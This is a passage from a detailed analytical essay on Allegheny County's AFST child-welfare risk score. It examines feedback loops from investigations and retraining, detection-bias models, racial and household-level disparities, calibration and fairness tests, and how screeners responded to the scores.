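After the county investigates a family, the family's next score can be higher even if nothing at home has changed. This could happen in four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Route | How it works in Allegheny County | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The referral enters the next score | The referral that led to the investigation counts as history when someone calls again | Documented in V2's variable list |
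| The investigation creates new records | It can add a founded allegation, an open case or a placement, and it may prompt other people to call | The new entries are documented, but estimates of the extra calls disagree |
| The score affects the decision | A high score makes screen-in the default for the next referral | Documented in the county's rules and screening data |
| Retraining | Developers refit the model on outcomes that its own scores influenced | Inferred |

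Critics sometimes write as if someone had observed the whole loop, but neither of the two works discussed here measures one. The ACLU audit describes removal from home as an outcome "informed by the tool, creating a feedback loop". Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023), in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, warn that predictive models could set off cycles of bias against Māori families. The concern is reasonable because every step is plausible, but the effects of the steps multiply, so if one step is weak, the whole loop is weak.

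### What an investigation adds to the file

Of the 31 history variables in V2, 16 count founded allegations, case openings and placements, so they can change only after the county has acted on a referral. In the invented example from earlier, a family with no record had a 6.9% predicted chance of placement, and one screened-out referral in the past year raised it to 11.9%. Suppose the county had instead investigated that referral and opened a case, and that a recent case opening adds 0.4 to the log-odds. The family's predicted chance of placement would then be 16.8% at the next referral.

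V2 has no variable for a cleared investigation, so if the investigator found nothing and opened no case, the prediction would stay at 11.9%. An investigation can raise the next score if the weights on these variables are positive, but a clean result can't lower it.

Some of the new entries may come from help the family accepted. V2 includes whether the alleged perpetrator has any behavioral health history in the county's data. The ACLU audited a slightly updated V2 and found that, among people whose other inputs were identical, those with this history scored zero to three points higher. So if an investigator persuades a father to start treatment at a publicly funded clinic, and someone later names him as an alleged perpetrator, the score may be higher because he accepted treatment. The audit doesn't measure how often investigations lead to a first treatment record, so this effect could be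 common or rare.

V2 also has flags for whether the people named in a referral had a county ID before the referral date, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues' published variable list. Staff probably create an ID when they first enter a child's name. If so, the child's flag will be on for every later referral, whatever the outcome of the first. The flag's weight could be positive or negative.

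The county could measure these direct effects fairly easily by taking families with two referrals, deleting the entries that the first investigation created, and recomputing the second score. Part of the difference from the original score would reflect real information about the child, since some investigations find real danger, so the difference would be an upper limit on how much the new entries inflate the score.

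### Two families with the same risk

A toy model helps to separate the loop from the gap it starts with. All the numbers are invented. Two children are in equal danger, but callers refer the first family 0.2 times a year and the second 0.4 times, perhaps because the second child sees more professionals. If referrals arrive independently, the chance of at least one in V2's longest window (548 days, or 1.5 years) is

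$$1 - e^{-0.2 \times 1.5} \approx 26\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - e^{-0.4 \times 1.5} \approx 45\%.$$

The second family will usually have the longer history, and there is no loop in the model yet.

Now let each referral cause $r$ further referrals on average, where $r$ is below 1. Those cause $r^2$ more, and so on, so each original referral leads to a total of $1 + r + r^2 + \dots = 1/(1-r)$ referrals, including itself. The long-run rate is therefore the starting rate divided by $1 - r$. With $r = 0.12$ for both families, the rates rise to 0.227 and 0.455 a year, but the ratio between them is still 2.

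The ratio changes only if $r$ differs between the families, which could happen, for example, if the county investigates them at different rates. Let $r = s \times q$, where $s$ is the chance that the county investigates a referral and $q$ is the number of further referrals each investigation causes. Suppose the county investigates 40% of the referrals about the first family and 70% of those about the second, because the second has a longer history.

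| Referrals caused by each investigation ($q$) | First family, referrals a year | Second family, referrals a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.202 | 0.406 | 2.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.227 | 0.506 | 2.23 |
| −0.1 | 0.192 | 0.374 | 1.94 |

The studies that counted reports from service workers suggest a value much closer to 0.02 than to 0.3, although they measured services and not investigation itself. At 0.02 the loop hardly matters, since removing it completely would only lower the ratio of the second family's referrals to the first's from 2.01 to 2.00. The second family would still have twice as many referrals for the same danger. So an agency that shows its investigations cause few new referrals has ruled out runaway feedback, but it hasn't shown that its referral counts measure danger.

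The toy model understates the problem in one respect, because it counts only referrals. If investigators open a case after one in five visits to either family, the first family gets 0.016 new cases a year and the second gets 0.056. The ratio is 3.5, even with $q$ at zero, because callers refer the second family twice as often and screeners are 1.75 times as likely to investigate each call. The same would be true of founded allegations. Counting only what an investigator has confirmed removes false calls, but it can also widen the gap between a closely watched family and a less watched one.

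### If investigations reduce later referrals

The last row of the table has a negative $q$, which would mean that investigations prevent more referrals than they cause. There is some evidence for this. Zhang and Coston report estimates from the Allegheny data that Coston and colleagues used. About 30% of cases would have another referral within six months if screeners closed every referral, and about 20% would if they investigated every one. That corresponds to a $q$ of roughly −0.1, which narrows the gap slightly.

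This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the same untestable assumption about recorded facts as the counterfactual model described earlier. It also covers only six months and concerns whether there was another referral, not how many. Fewer referrals don't necessarily mean a safer child, either. Still, nobody should assume the sign of $q$. If it is negative, a tool that sends more investigators to families with long histories will shrink the gap in later referrals, though it could widen the gap in case openings.

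### How much the score can add

In the toy model, the score can affect only $s$, the chance of investigation, which limits how much harm it can do through extra referrals. At the extreme, the county would investigate every referral about the second family and none about the first, and the ratio would be $2/(1-q)$, which is 2.04 if $q$ is 0.02 and 2.86 if $q$ is 0.3.

Allegheny was never close to that extreme. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the AFST raised screen-in rates mainly for families with the highest scores, but screeners often investigated these families anyway. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, before the tool screeners closed about one in four of the highest-risk referrals without investigation. The tool could therefore add at most 25 investigations per 100 such referrals, which would cause half a further referral if $q$ is 0.02 and seven or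 eight if $q$ is 0.3.

The effect on other records could be larger. Investigations would rise by a third, from 75 to 100, so these families could collect up to a third more founded allegations and case openings. The increase would probably be smaller, because supervisors override many of the defaults and the referrals that screeners used to close were presumably less serious on average.

### A Markov model of recorded history

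Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors test a man more often for prostate cancer if they know his father had it, so they find a larger share of the cancers in families with a known history. *Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (Sharvit and Mandel, 2026) builds a general model of this process. The model also fits child protection fairly well, with an incident of maltreatment in place of a cancer and a referral in place of a diagnosis.

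The model divides time into intervals, such as years. In each interval an event may happen, and if it does, someone may detect it. The model has two clocks for each person. The true clock counts the intervals since the last event, and the observed clock counts the intervals since the last *detected* event. Both stop counting at a final state that means "nothing recent". The chance of a new event, $a_i$, depends on the true clock. The chance that someone detects it, $d_j$, depends on the observed clock, because people who know of a recent event look harder. Together the two clocks form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one.

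The main result follows in one line. Suppose that history has no effect on danger, so the chance of an event is always $a$. Then the chance of a *recorded* event for someone whose observed clock is in state $j$ is $a\,d_j$, and the ratio between two states is

$$\frac{a\,d_i}{a\,d_j} = \frac{d_i}{d_j}.$$

The data show a history effect as large as the difference in detection, even though history has no real effect. In County B from the previous section, for example, 43% of families with a referral one year had another the next year, compared with 24% of families without one. The model produces those figures if an incident happens in 60% of families every year, and someone reports it 72% of the time after a recent referral but 40% of the time otherwise.

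When history does matter, incomplete detection also has an effect in the other direction. The group with no recent record then includes people whose recent events nobody noticed, which makes that group look more dangerous than it would with a complete record and so hides part of the real difference. Sharvit and Mandel calculate both effects for a common event, using five history states and different detection rates:

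| Detection after a very recent record / with no recent record | Apparent ratio if history has no effect | Apparent ratio if the true ratio is 1.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% / 35% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 40% / 30% | 1.33 | 1.65 |
| 65% / 13% | 5.00 | 6.01 |
| 85% / 5% | 17.00 | 20.17 |

The last two rows are much more extreme than the child-protection evidence supports. The first two are more realistic, and in them the apparent ratio could be too low or too high. Past referrals could therefore *understate* the danger to a child if most maltreatment goes unreported and a record has little effect on who reports the next incident.

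The model can also be used to estimate the true association from an observed one. In a study that Sharvit and Mandel use as an example, men with a family history of prostate cancer had 2.3 times the odds of the disease. If doctors detect 52% of cancers in these men and 38% in others, the true risk ratio is about 1.7, with a range of 1.2 to 2.5. When events are rare, dividing the observed ratio by the detection ratio gives nearly the same answer. So if families with a referral last year are three times as likely to have one this year, and contact with the agency makes people 10% more likely to report, the ratio without that extra reporting would be about 2.7. A developer could repeat this calculation with different assumptions about detection to see whether any plausible one removes the effect.

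Three of the model's assumptions fit hotlines badly. First, it assumes there are no false positives, but many referrals are mistaken or malicious. If contact with the agency also brings more of these, the distortion grows. Second, it assumes that detection doesn't change later danger, but an investigation may protect the child. (Sharvit and Mandel mention a similar complication with colonoscopies, where doctors remove the growths they find.) Third, it gives everyone with the same history the same chances, so it leaves out lasting differences in how closely people watch different families. Those differences are the starting gap in the toy model, and the correction above doesn't address them.

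### Incidents the agency discovers and incidents the public reports

In Sharvit and Mandel's model, the distortion settles at a fixed level. It can be worse in predictive policing, where police use past crime records to decide where to patrol. Ensign and colleagues (2018), whose work Sharvit and Mandel compare with their own, showed mathematically that police can keep returning to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

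An urn of red and blue balls, one color for each of two neighborhoods, can model this feedback. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that neighborhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color. Suppose a patrol has a 50% chance of finding a crime in either neighborhood, and the urn starts with six red balls and four blue. On average, the red neighborhood will keep getting 60% of the patrols. The police never learn that the two neighborhoods are alike, because they find crime only where they patrol.

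A small real difference between neighborhoods is enough to eventually send nearly all patrols to one of them. Suppose patrols find a crime 50% of the time in the red neighborhood and 40% in the blue, and the urn starts with equal numbers of red and blue balls. By the time the blue balls have increased a hundredfold, the red balls have increased roughly three hundredfold. The red neighborhood then gets about three-quarters of the patrols, and its share keeps rising toward 100%.

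These are *discovered* incidents. *Reported* incidents reach the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose discovery rates are equal again, and residents of each neighborhood also have a 50% chance each day of reporting a crime, which adds a ball of their color. The shares now drift to an even split from any starting point. But if residents of the blue neighborhood report half as often, the red share settles at two-thirds. Reports from the public stop the runaway process, but they send more patrols to the neighborhood that reports more, even though crime is the same in both.

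Most hotline referrals resemble reported incidents, because someone can refer a family that no investigator has visited. Referral counts are therefore unlikely to cause runaway feedback in the AFST, but the tool can still settle on the wrong ratio, as it does in the toy model. Founded allegations and case openings are closer to discoveries because they come from the agency's own inquiry, as does a referral from a caseworker who is already visiting the home. A developer should therefore separate inputs that anyone can add from those that only the agency can add, and watch the second group more closely for feedback.

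### Retraining on outcomes the scores influenced

Placement also depends on what the agency discovers, so a tool that changes whom the county investigates changes the training data for its next version.

This could not have affected V2's original weights, because Vaithianathan and colleagues followed their 2010 to 2014 referrals only until July 31, 2016, and screeners began seeing scores that August. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) gives the same range of referral dates for V1. The ACLU's remark about a feedback loop therefore holds for measurements of the live tool's accuracy, but not for the data behind V2.

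It is less clear whether earlier scores affected V3's training data. V3 went live in July 2019, so if it also needed two years of outcomes, its newest training referrals could date from about mid-2017, nearly a year after screeners first saw scores. Older referrals could be affected as well. A child might be referred in 2015 and again in late 2016, and the second referral could receive a high score and lead to an investigation and a placement, all within the first referral's two-year window. Anyone judging V3 should ask the county for the last referral date and the last outcome date in the training data.

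It is easy to assume that retraining would always push the scores of families with long histories upward. In this invented example it depends on which referrals the developers include:

| 100 referrals about families with long histories | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 50 | 80 |
| Placed | 15 | 18 |
| Placement rate among all referrals | 15% | 18% |
| Placement rate among investigated referrals | 30% | 22.5% |

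The tool adds 30 investigations of less serious cases, and three of them end in placement. For simplicity, this example assumes that no screened-out child is placed. A model trained on all referrals would then predict a higher risk than before for children with long histories, while one trained only on investigated referrals would predict a lower risk. V2 used only investigated referrals, which is like dividing the crimes that police find by the number of patrols. This removes much of the upward feedback, but some remains because the target still includes placements that follow later referrals.

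Even the direction of the effect in Allegheny is uncertain. If the tool had mostly added weaker cases, a smaller share of investigations should have led to an open case. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes one evaluation in which that share rose and another in which case openings fell by 20%. In the second evaluation, however, case openings fell by a similar proportion for CPS referrals, which the score can't affect.

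Retraining can also lower scores because investigations prevent harm. Suppose 40% of children in a group will come to harm if the county doesn't investigate, and 10% if it does. The first model scores them high, the county investigates all of them, and the new data show a harm rate of 10%. The next model, trained on those data, scores them too low, screeners close their referrals, and the rate goes back to 40%. Coston and colleagues saw signs of the first half of this cycle in their Allegheny re-referral data. Their ordinary model identified more high-risk cases among screened-out children than among those the county had investigated, served or placed, probably because those interventions had lowered the chance of another referral.

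### What weakens or strengthens the loop

The most useful safeguard in Allegheny is that investigators and caseworkers don't see the score, except possibly in the field-screening unit. If they saw it, a high score could itself lead to entries in the family's record that raise the next score. The family's history can still influence the investigation, because investigators can read the file, but the score doesn't directly add to that influence.

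The county can also merge several referrals about the same incident into one, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note. This matters more for closely watched families, because three people may be in a position to report the same bruise. A buyer should check whether merged referrals also count as one in the model's inputs. Limiting how far back the inputs go and deleting old records also weaken the feedback loop, because an entry then can't raise scores indefinitely.

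Using the highest score in the household strengthens this feedback effect, because a new entry in one child's file can be enough to trigger the high-risk protocol. A screener may also count the same history twice, once when reading the file and again through a score that already includes it. Some screeners seem to correct for this. The ACLU cites research in which screeners believed that families with earlier agency involvement got higher scores, and sometimes disregarded scores they thought mainly reflected poverty.

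Fixed cut-offs are a less obvious problem. According to the same audit, the tool was still ranking children against test data from 2010 to 2014 in 2021. As more families collect flags that never expire, more of them can exceed the old cut-offs. This leads to more investigations, which add more entries to families' records. Ranking children against recent referrals would keep the share of high scores roughly constant, but it wouldn't change which children rank highest.

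Screeners are also poorly placed to notice this. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners normally don't learn what happened to a family after they decide to investigate or close a referral. They don't find out whether they were right to doubt a high score and close the referral, or when a visit prompted by a high score turned up nothing. In 2024 the county listed tailored feedback on overrides among its future tasks.

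## How scores differ between groups of families

A model can use only recorded history, and some groups of American families have far more of it than others. Black children are 88% more likely than White children to be investigated by age 18, and over twice as likely to enter foster care, according to national estimates that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. In 2019, agencies identified 13.8 of every 1,000 Black children as victims of maltreatment, compared with 7.8 of every 1,000 White children.

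In Allegheny County, 13.5% of residents are Black, but about half of referrals involve at least one Black child. The referral figure overstates the share of referred children who are Black, because a referral of four siblings counts even if only one of them is Black. In V2's data, which had a separate record for each child, 44% of records were about Black children.

Most referred families have been poor at some point. The ACLU found that 97% of Black households and 80% of other households in the county's referral data had a record of eligibility for public benefits.

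### Unequal danger or unequal reporting

If incidents of maltreatment are 1.5 times as common in one group as in another, and each is 1.25 times as likely to be reported, the first group will have $1.5 \times 1.25 \approx 1.88$ times as many reported incidents, which matches the national gap in investigations. The ratio would be the same if incidents were 1.88 times as common and equally likely to be reported, or equally common and 1.88 times as likely to be reported. We can't tell from agency records alone which of these is the case.

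Researchers who think the gap mainly reflects need therefore look for measures that don't depend on hotlines. In 2011, Drake and colleagues compared racial differences in substantiated abuse with those in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth, and found them largely consistent. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this to suggest that the same underlying risk factors may drive both sets of differences. The comparison is fairly good evidence that Black children face more hardship of the kind that goes with maltreatment. But these health outcomes don't measure maltreatment itself, so the comparison can't rule out extra reporting of Black families on top of a real difference in danger.

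Deaths are a closer measure of the harm. AEI's *Reducing Racial Disparities in Foster Care Might Endanger Black Children*, an opinion piece, puts Black children's risk of dying from maltreatment at three times that of White children. That ratio is larger than 1.88, so if deaths are a fair guide to danger in general, agencies investigate Black children too little. That assumption is doubtful, because most referrals allege neglect that is nowhere near fatal, and a modest difference in average danger can produce a much larger ratio among the most extreme cases.

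The gap also shrinks when researchers control for income. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced the racial differences in referrals, victimization and placement, and sometimes reversed them. Child Welfare Monitor's *What is the cause of racial disparity in child welfare?* (2023), a blog post on the need side of the dispute, describes research that found similar or slightly lower rates for Black children. The raw rates are far apart, so that result must depend on what the researchers adjusted for.

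Controlling for income is a reasonable way to test whether people treat Black families differently from equally poor White families. It can't show whether people report poor families of every race too readily, because it removes that effect along with any real effect of poverty on children.

There is also direct evidence of unequal treatment. In several older studies, doctors were more likely to report possible abuse in Black children and more likely to miss it in White children. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan. Referrals about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than referrals about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for up to 19% of this gap and investigators for the rest.

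The Michigan gap was concentrated among children who had potential for future maltreatment. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern nationally, with a gap five times as large among those children as among the rest. So part of the unequal treatment may be that agencies leave White children in dangerous homes. The national gap narrowed between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer Black children who had that potential, which may have put some of them at greater risk.

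Dorothy Roberts, a law professor, argues in *Torn Apart* that the child-welfare system punishes Black families for poverty and should be abolished. Her argument doesn't depend on workers being biased. Child Welfare Monitor's hostile review, *Torn apart*, concedes she doesn't claim that bias within the system, rather than different levels of maltreatment, explains why Black children are overrepresented in it. On her view, even a score that measured danger perfectly could do harm, because it would send more families to an agency that responds to hardship by separating them.

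Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* that tools for predicting child maltreatment "oversample the poor", according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). A county data warehouse records people who use public clinics and benefits, but contains much less about people who pay for private help. Chouldechova and colleagues, who include developers of the AFST, accept that agencies hold more data on some families "simply by dint of being poor and on welfare."

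Black children probably face more danger on average, and people probably also treat them differently from other children at the same level of danger. The evidence for both is good, but the size of each effect is uncertain. A model trained on the records reflects both effects.

### Scores by race in versions 1 and 2

V1 did not use race as an input, but its scores still differed greatly by race. These figures come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2017 report:

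| V1 risk group | Share of all referrals | Black children's share of the group | Placed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 19% | 1.8% |
| Medium | 28% | 33% | 4.4% |
| High | 27% | 41% | 8.9% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 51% | 22.3% |
| All | 100% | 37% | 9.7% |

The table gives the racial makeup of each risk group. A family would want to know the reverse, which is how likely a Black or non-Black child was to land in the top group:

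$$P(\text{mandatory} \mid \text{Black}) = \frac{0.514 \times 0.24}{0.371} \approx 33\%, \qquad P(\text{mandatory} \mid \text{non-Black}) = \frac{0.486 \times 0.24}{0.629} \approx 19\%.$$

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found similar numbers. The tool suggested investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and less than 21% of cases involving White children, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. These figures do not cover what screeners did with the suggestions.

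The developers also built a version that included race. In that version, Black children made up 56% of the mandatory group and 15% of the low group. They made up 37% of all referrals, and leaving race out removed only about a quarter of their overrepresentation in the mandatory group. Including race slightly improved the prediction of placement, but in both versions 49% of the children involved in a death or near-death from maltreatment were in the mandatory group. The developers recommended leaving race out, but warned that race would still affect scores through correlated inputs such as criminal justice history.

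Race is not a factor in the score, as the county's 2017 report and Rittenhouse and colleagues both make clear, but some critics have described the inputs wrongly. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which analyzed the tool for the ACLU, lists race among them.

V2's scores ranked Black children slightly less accurately than non-Black children. Vaithianathan and colleagues report an AUC of 74.4% for Black children (95% interval 72.8–76.0%) and 77.4% for non-Black children (75.6–79.1%). The intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is probably real. If the two samples are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

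In V1's re-referral model, the gap was about twice as large, with AUCs of 67% and 73% when race was left out. Perhaps new referrals about Black children depend more on who happens to be watching, which isn't in the model's data. The gap could also arise simply because most children in a group have long records, which would bunch their scores together and make them hard for any model to rank.

A separate AUC for each race also leaves out comparisons *between* races, and screeners handle all families in one queue. In this invented example, each group has two children who were later placed and two who were not:

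| | Scores of placed children | Scores of children not placed | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15, 11 | 12, 5 | 0.75 |
| Group B | 19, 14 | 16, 9 | 0.75 |

The model looks equally good for both groups, but comparing children across groups shows a difference. Group B's placed children score higher than group A's unplaced children in all four pairs. Group A's placed children score higher than group B's unplaced children in only two of four, because one unplaced child in group B scores higher than both of them. The ACLU's auditors calculated this kind of cross-group AUC for the AFST and found significantly worse performance for Black people, whichever way they combined the scores within a household.

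### Why a calibrated score can still be unfair

Developers often defend a score by showing that it is calibrated, which means that a given score goes with the same rate of the outcome in every group. If $S$ is the score, $Y$ is placement and $G$ is the group, then for every score $s$ and group $g$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=g) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues tested a close copy of V1 on 14,417 records of investigated children and found that its top scores understated Black children's chance of placement relative to White children's. Among children who scored 20, 50% of Black children and 30% of White children were later placed. A White child with a 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child with an 18. The researchers ran similar checks by poverty status and sex and found no strong sign of bias.

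However, the test works only if placement reflects the same level of danger in both groups, and the Michigan study gives reason to doubt that. Suppose Black and White children who score 20 are in equal danger, and 30% of the White children are placed. If the Michigan disparity of 55% also held in Allegheny, $30\% \times 1.55 = 46.5\%$ of the Black children would be placed, which is close to the 50% observed. Unequal placement decisions would then explain most of the apparent miscalibration. Chouldechova and colleagues considered recalibrating the scores within each racial group, but in this scenario that would be a mistake, because it would raise Black children's scores to match the unequal decisions. Michigan's figure may not apply to Allegheny, so this is only a possibility, but a developer should rule it out before recalibrating.

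A score can pass the test perfectly even if it relies on history that was recorded more fully for one group than for another. In another invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 children, and 200 in each group are in serious danger. More people watch the families in group B, so more of those families have long histories and high scores. Agencies place only children who are in serious danger, but they miss some of these children.

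| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a high score | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, placed | 30 (30%) | 90 (30%) |
| Of these, in serious danger | 60 (60%) | 100 (33%) |
| Children with a low score | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, placed | 45 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Of these, in serious danger | 140 (16%) | 100 (14%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated for placement, yet group B has three times as many high scores for the same amount of danger, and a high score in group B is much weaker evidence that a child is in danger. This works because the chance of placement is the product of two things:

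$$P(\text{placed}) = P(\text{in danger}) \times P(\text{agency finds and places the child} \mid \text{in danger}).$$

For high scorers, the product is $0.60 \times 0.50$ in group A and $0.33 \times 0.90$ in group B, or 0.30 in both. Closer watching creates longer histories, which make a high score less informative, but it also helps the agency find more of the children who are in danger. A calibration test measures only the product, so the two effects cancel out.

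The same example shows why different fairness tests can disagree. Among children who were never placed, 8% in group A and 24% in group B have a high score, so group B's false-positive rate is three times as high even though the score is perfectly calibrated. When groups have different placement rates, any calibrated score that predicts imperfectly will have some imbalance like this. In the V1 copy, children recorded as mixed-race had a significantly higher false-positive rate than others at the cut-off the researchers examined.

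Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test", in which one considers which objections would remain if a tool predicted placement with perfect accuracy. The racial difference in AUC would disappear. The concern that placement reflects danger better for some groups than for others would remain, as would Roberts's objection to what the agency does with the prediction, so a developer can't answer either by predicting placement more accurately.

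### One score for the whole household

The ACLU's auditors had the weights of the V2 model in use in July 2021, the county's records from 2010 to 2014 and three months of live data. When they scored children individually, similar percentages of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. The groups differed more when the auditors followed the county's practice and used the highest score in each household. Under the high-risk protocol, 33% of Black households were labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households.

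The tool could instead have shown every child's score, or only the alleged victim's. The county has a reason not to rely on the alleged victim's score, since its staff must assess every child on a referral and said the choice of which child to list as the victim is somewhat arbitrary.

Household size probably explains some of the racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that referrals involving Black children tend to involve more children. The audit's definition of a Black household may add to this pattern, because it includes any household where the county has recorded someone on the referral as Black, which is more likely when the referral lists more people. But Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children, so size doesn't explain the whole gap.

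Records of race contain errors too. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues compared investigators' records with children's self-reported race and found that investigators had misclassified 8% to 9% of Black and White children. These errors hid about 24% of the unwarranted disparity in placement, so gaps measured using recorded race may be too small.

ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* states that the household rule "could have" created unequal outcomes, because the auditors modeled the scores on data from before the tool went live. The caveat is fair, but the Carnegie Mellon researchers' figures are nearly the same. The household rule also makes published accuracy figures harder to rely on, because developers usually test whether each child's score predicts that child's placement, while screeners see one result per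 referral. When the auditors tested the tool in a way closer to how the county uses it, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and wider racial differences.

### Removing flags that never expire

The tool also has "ever-in" inputs, which record whether a person has *ever* appeared in a given system, however long ago and whatever the reason. Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that V2 had dropped public-benefit records, but the auditors still count benefits among the ever-in inputs. These flags are much more common in Black households:

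| Someone on the referral has ever had | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| A juvenile probation record | 27% | 9% |
| A record with the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligibility for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Jail records count even for people who were not convicted, as do benefits records for people who enrolled in Medicaid but never used it.

The auditors retrained the model without the ever-in inputs, and its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing just the juvenile probation data also lowered the AUC to 0.737, and among families with a juvenile probation record, the share labeled high-risk fell by over 10%. Even when the auditors removed the ever-in, juvenile probation and behavioral health inputs together, the AUC fell by less than 0.01.

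The racial gap was widest among referrals that named at least five people. The original model would have recommended that 47.4% of those about Black households and 30% of those about non-Black households be screened in, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the ever-in inputs, the gap was 15.6 points.

The ACLU concludes that including such flags is a policy choice, since accuracy hardly depends on it. That seems right, but removing them would also do little to narrow the gap, since about nine-tenths of it remained without them. The other inputs probably carry much of the same information.

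All of these retrained models kept earlier referrals, allegations and case openings as inputs, so the audit can't show how much of the remaining 15.6-point gap comes from that history, from other inputs or from real differences in danger. Refitting the model without referral counts, as suggested earlier, would help if the county also compared the gap between these two groups. Removing jail and probation flags had a small effect, but removing referral counts may not, because referral history comes from the agency's own work and may be more closely tied to placement.

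### Disabled parents, users of public services and custody disputes

The same problem affects any group with unusual records, though race gets most of the attention. If two fathers have the same depression, but one is treated at a publicly funded clinic and the other through private insurance, only the first is likely to have a behavioral health record in the county's data. The version of V2 that the ACLU audited had three such inputs: whether the alleged victim had a behavioral health history, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how many days had passed since a parent last used services. V1 and V3 also include recorded diagnoses, some of which count as disabilities under federal law.

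HRDAG writes that the Justice Department became concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities, and gives attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as an example of a condition that could lead to a flag. HRDAG's title refers to confirmed bias, but its text reports only that the tool *could* be discriminating. The scores of people who differed only in the alleged perpetrator's behavioral health flag show that the flag can add points, but not that a parent lost a child because of it. The county can reasonably argue that untreated mental illness or addiction sometimes endangers children. However, the flag records treatment, and retraining without the behavioral health data left the AUC almost unchanged, so the county would lose little by dropping the flag.

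Use of public benefits affected V1 more directly. Its placement model included the share of the past year in which a parent had received cash welfare, and the share of recent years in which other children on the referral had received food stamps. Two equally poor families could therefore get different scores because only one had applied for help. The weights could be positive or negative, so we can't tell from the list of inputs alone whether receiving benefits raised a family's score.

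Parents in custody disputes have a different problem, because their referral history may come largely from one person. The developers dropped the re-referral model partly because of such families, but V2 still counts referrals, and its history inputs are the same whether three calls came from a former partner or from three different teachers. A county could check whether this matters by matching referrals to open custody cases in family court. If children in those cases are placed much less often than other children with the same score, the tool is overstating their risk.

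## What happened to screening decisions once workers saw the score

A score affects a family only if someone acts on it. Workers have usually looked through the family's record before they see the score, so whether it changes their decision depends partly on what they think it adds to that record.

### How workers read a score built on history

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers decide together which referrals to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 referrals. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance of placement within two years. The score uses 460 variables from past records and nothing from the new referral. On average, teams spent three minutes on the family's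 earlier record, four and a half on the new allegation and three on discussion. Teams that could see the score opened it only after these steps.

The teams mostly ignored middling scores. One caseworker called them "useless", and another didn't know what to make of a score of 12. The screen also showed the placement rate for each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score.

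Workers treated the score largely as a summary of a family's history. Some teams made a game of guessing it and expected a high number whenever a family had many earlier referrals. Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's decision, but workers usually explained away one that conflicted with it, often by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

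Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a team saw the score, both toward more scrutiny. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider an ambiguous allegation of physical abuse. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert the coworkers handling another open referral about the same child.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but this evidence is weaker because their estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by about 60% or raising them by about 80%. The transcripts also come from the tool's early days in one county, and the workers knew they were on camera. In a larger trial of the same tool, which the paper cites, workers with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals.

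Screeners in Allegheny County had similar doubts about the AFST. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in July 2021. Nine of them thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies and too low if they had little. One described a family that the county had just investigated and cleared. An anonymous caller then repeated the allegation, and the score was high again. The flaw is real, because V2 counts the new referral but has no input for the cleared investigation.

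Workers can also be wrong about how a tool works. Some in Douglas County expected parents with criminal records to get high scores, but that tool doesn't use criminal records. A worker who dismisses a high score because of a mistake like this may be ignoring useful information.

### When the score was wrong

A fault in the AFST provided an unplanned test of how much screeners relied on it. Between August 2016 and December 2017, database queries sometimes returned zero for counts and flags that should have been higher, so the tool could treat a family with a record as if it had none. Screeners could still see the true record in the county's system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with those screeners had been shown.

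The tool changed which families the county investigated. The overall screen-in rate stayed around 45%, but the rate for referrals whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterward.

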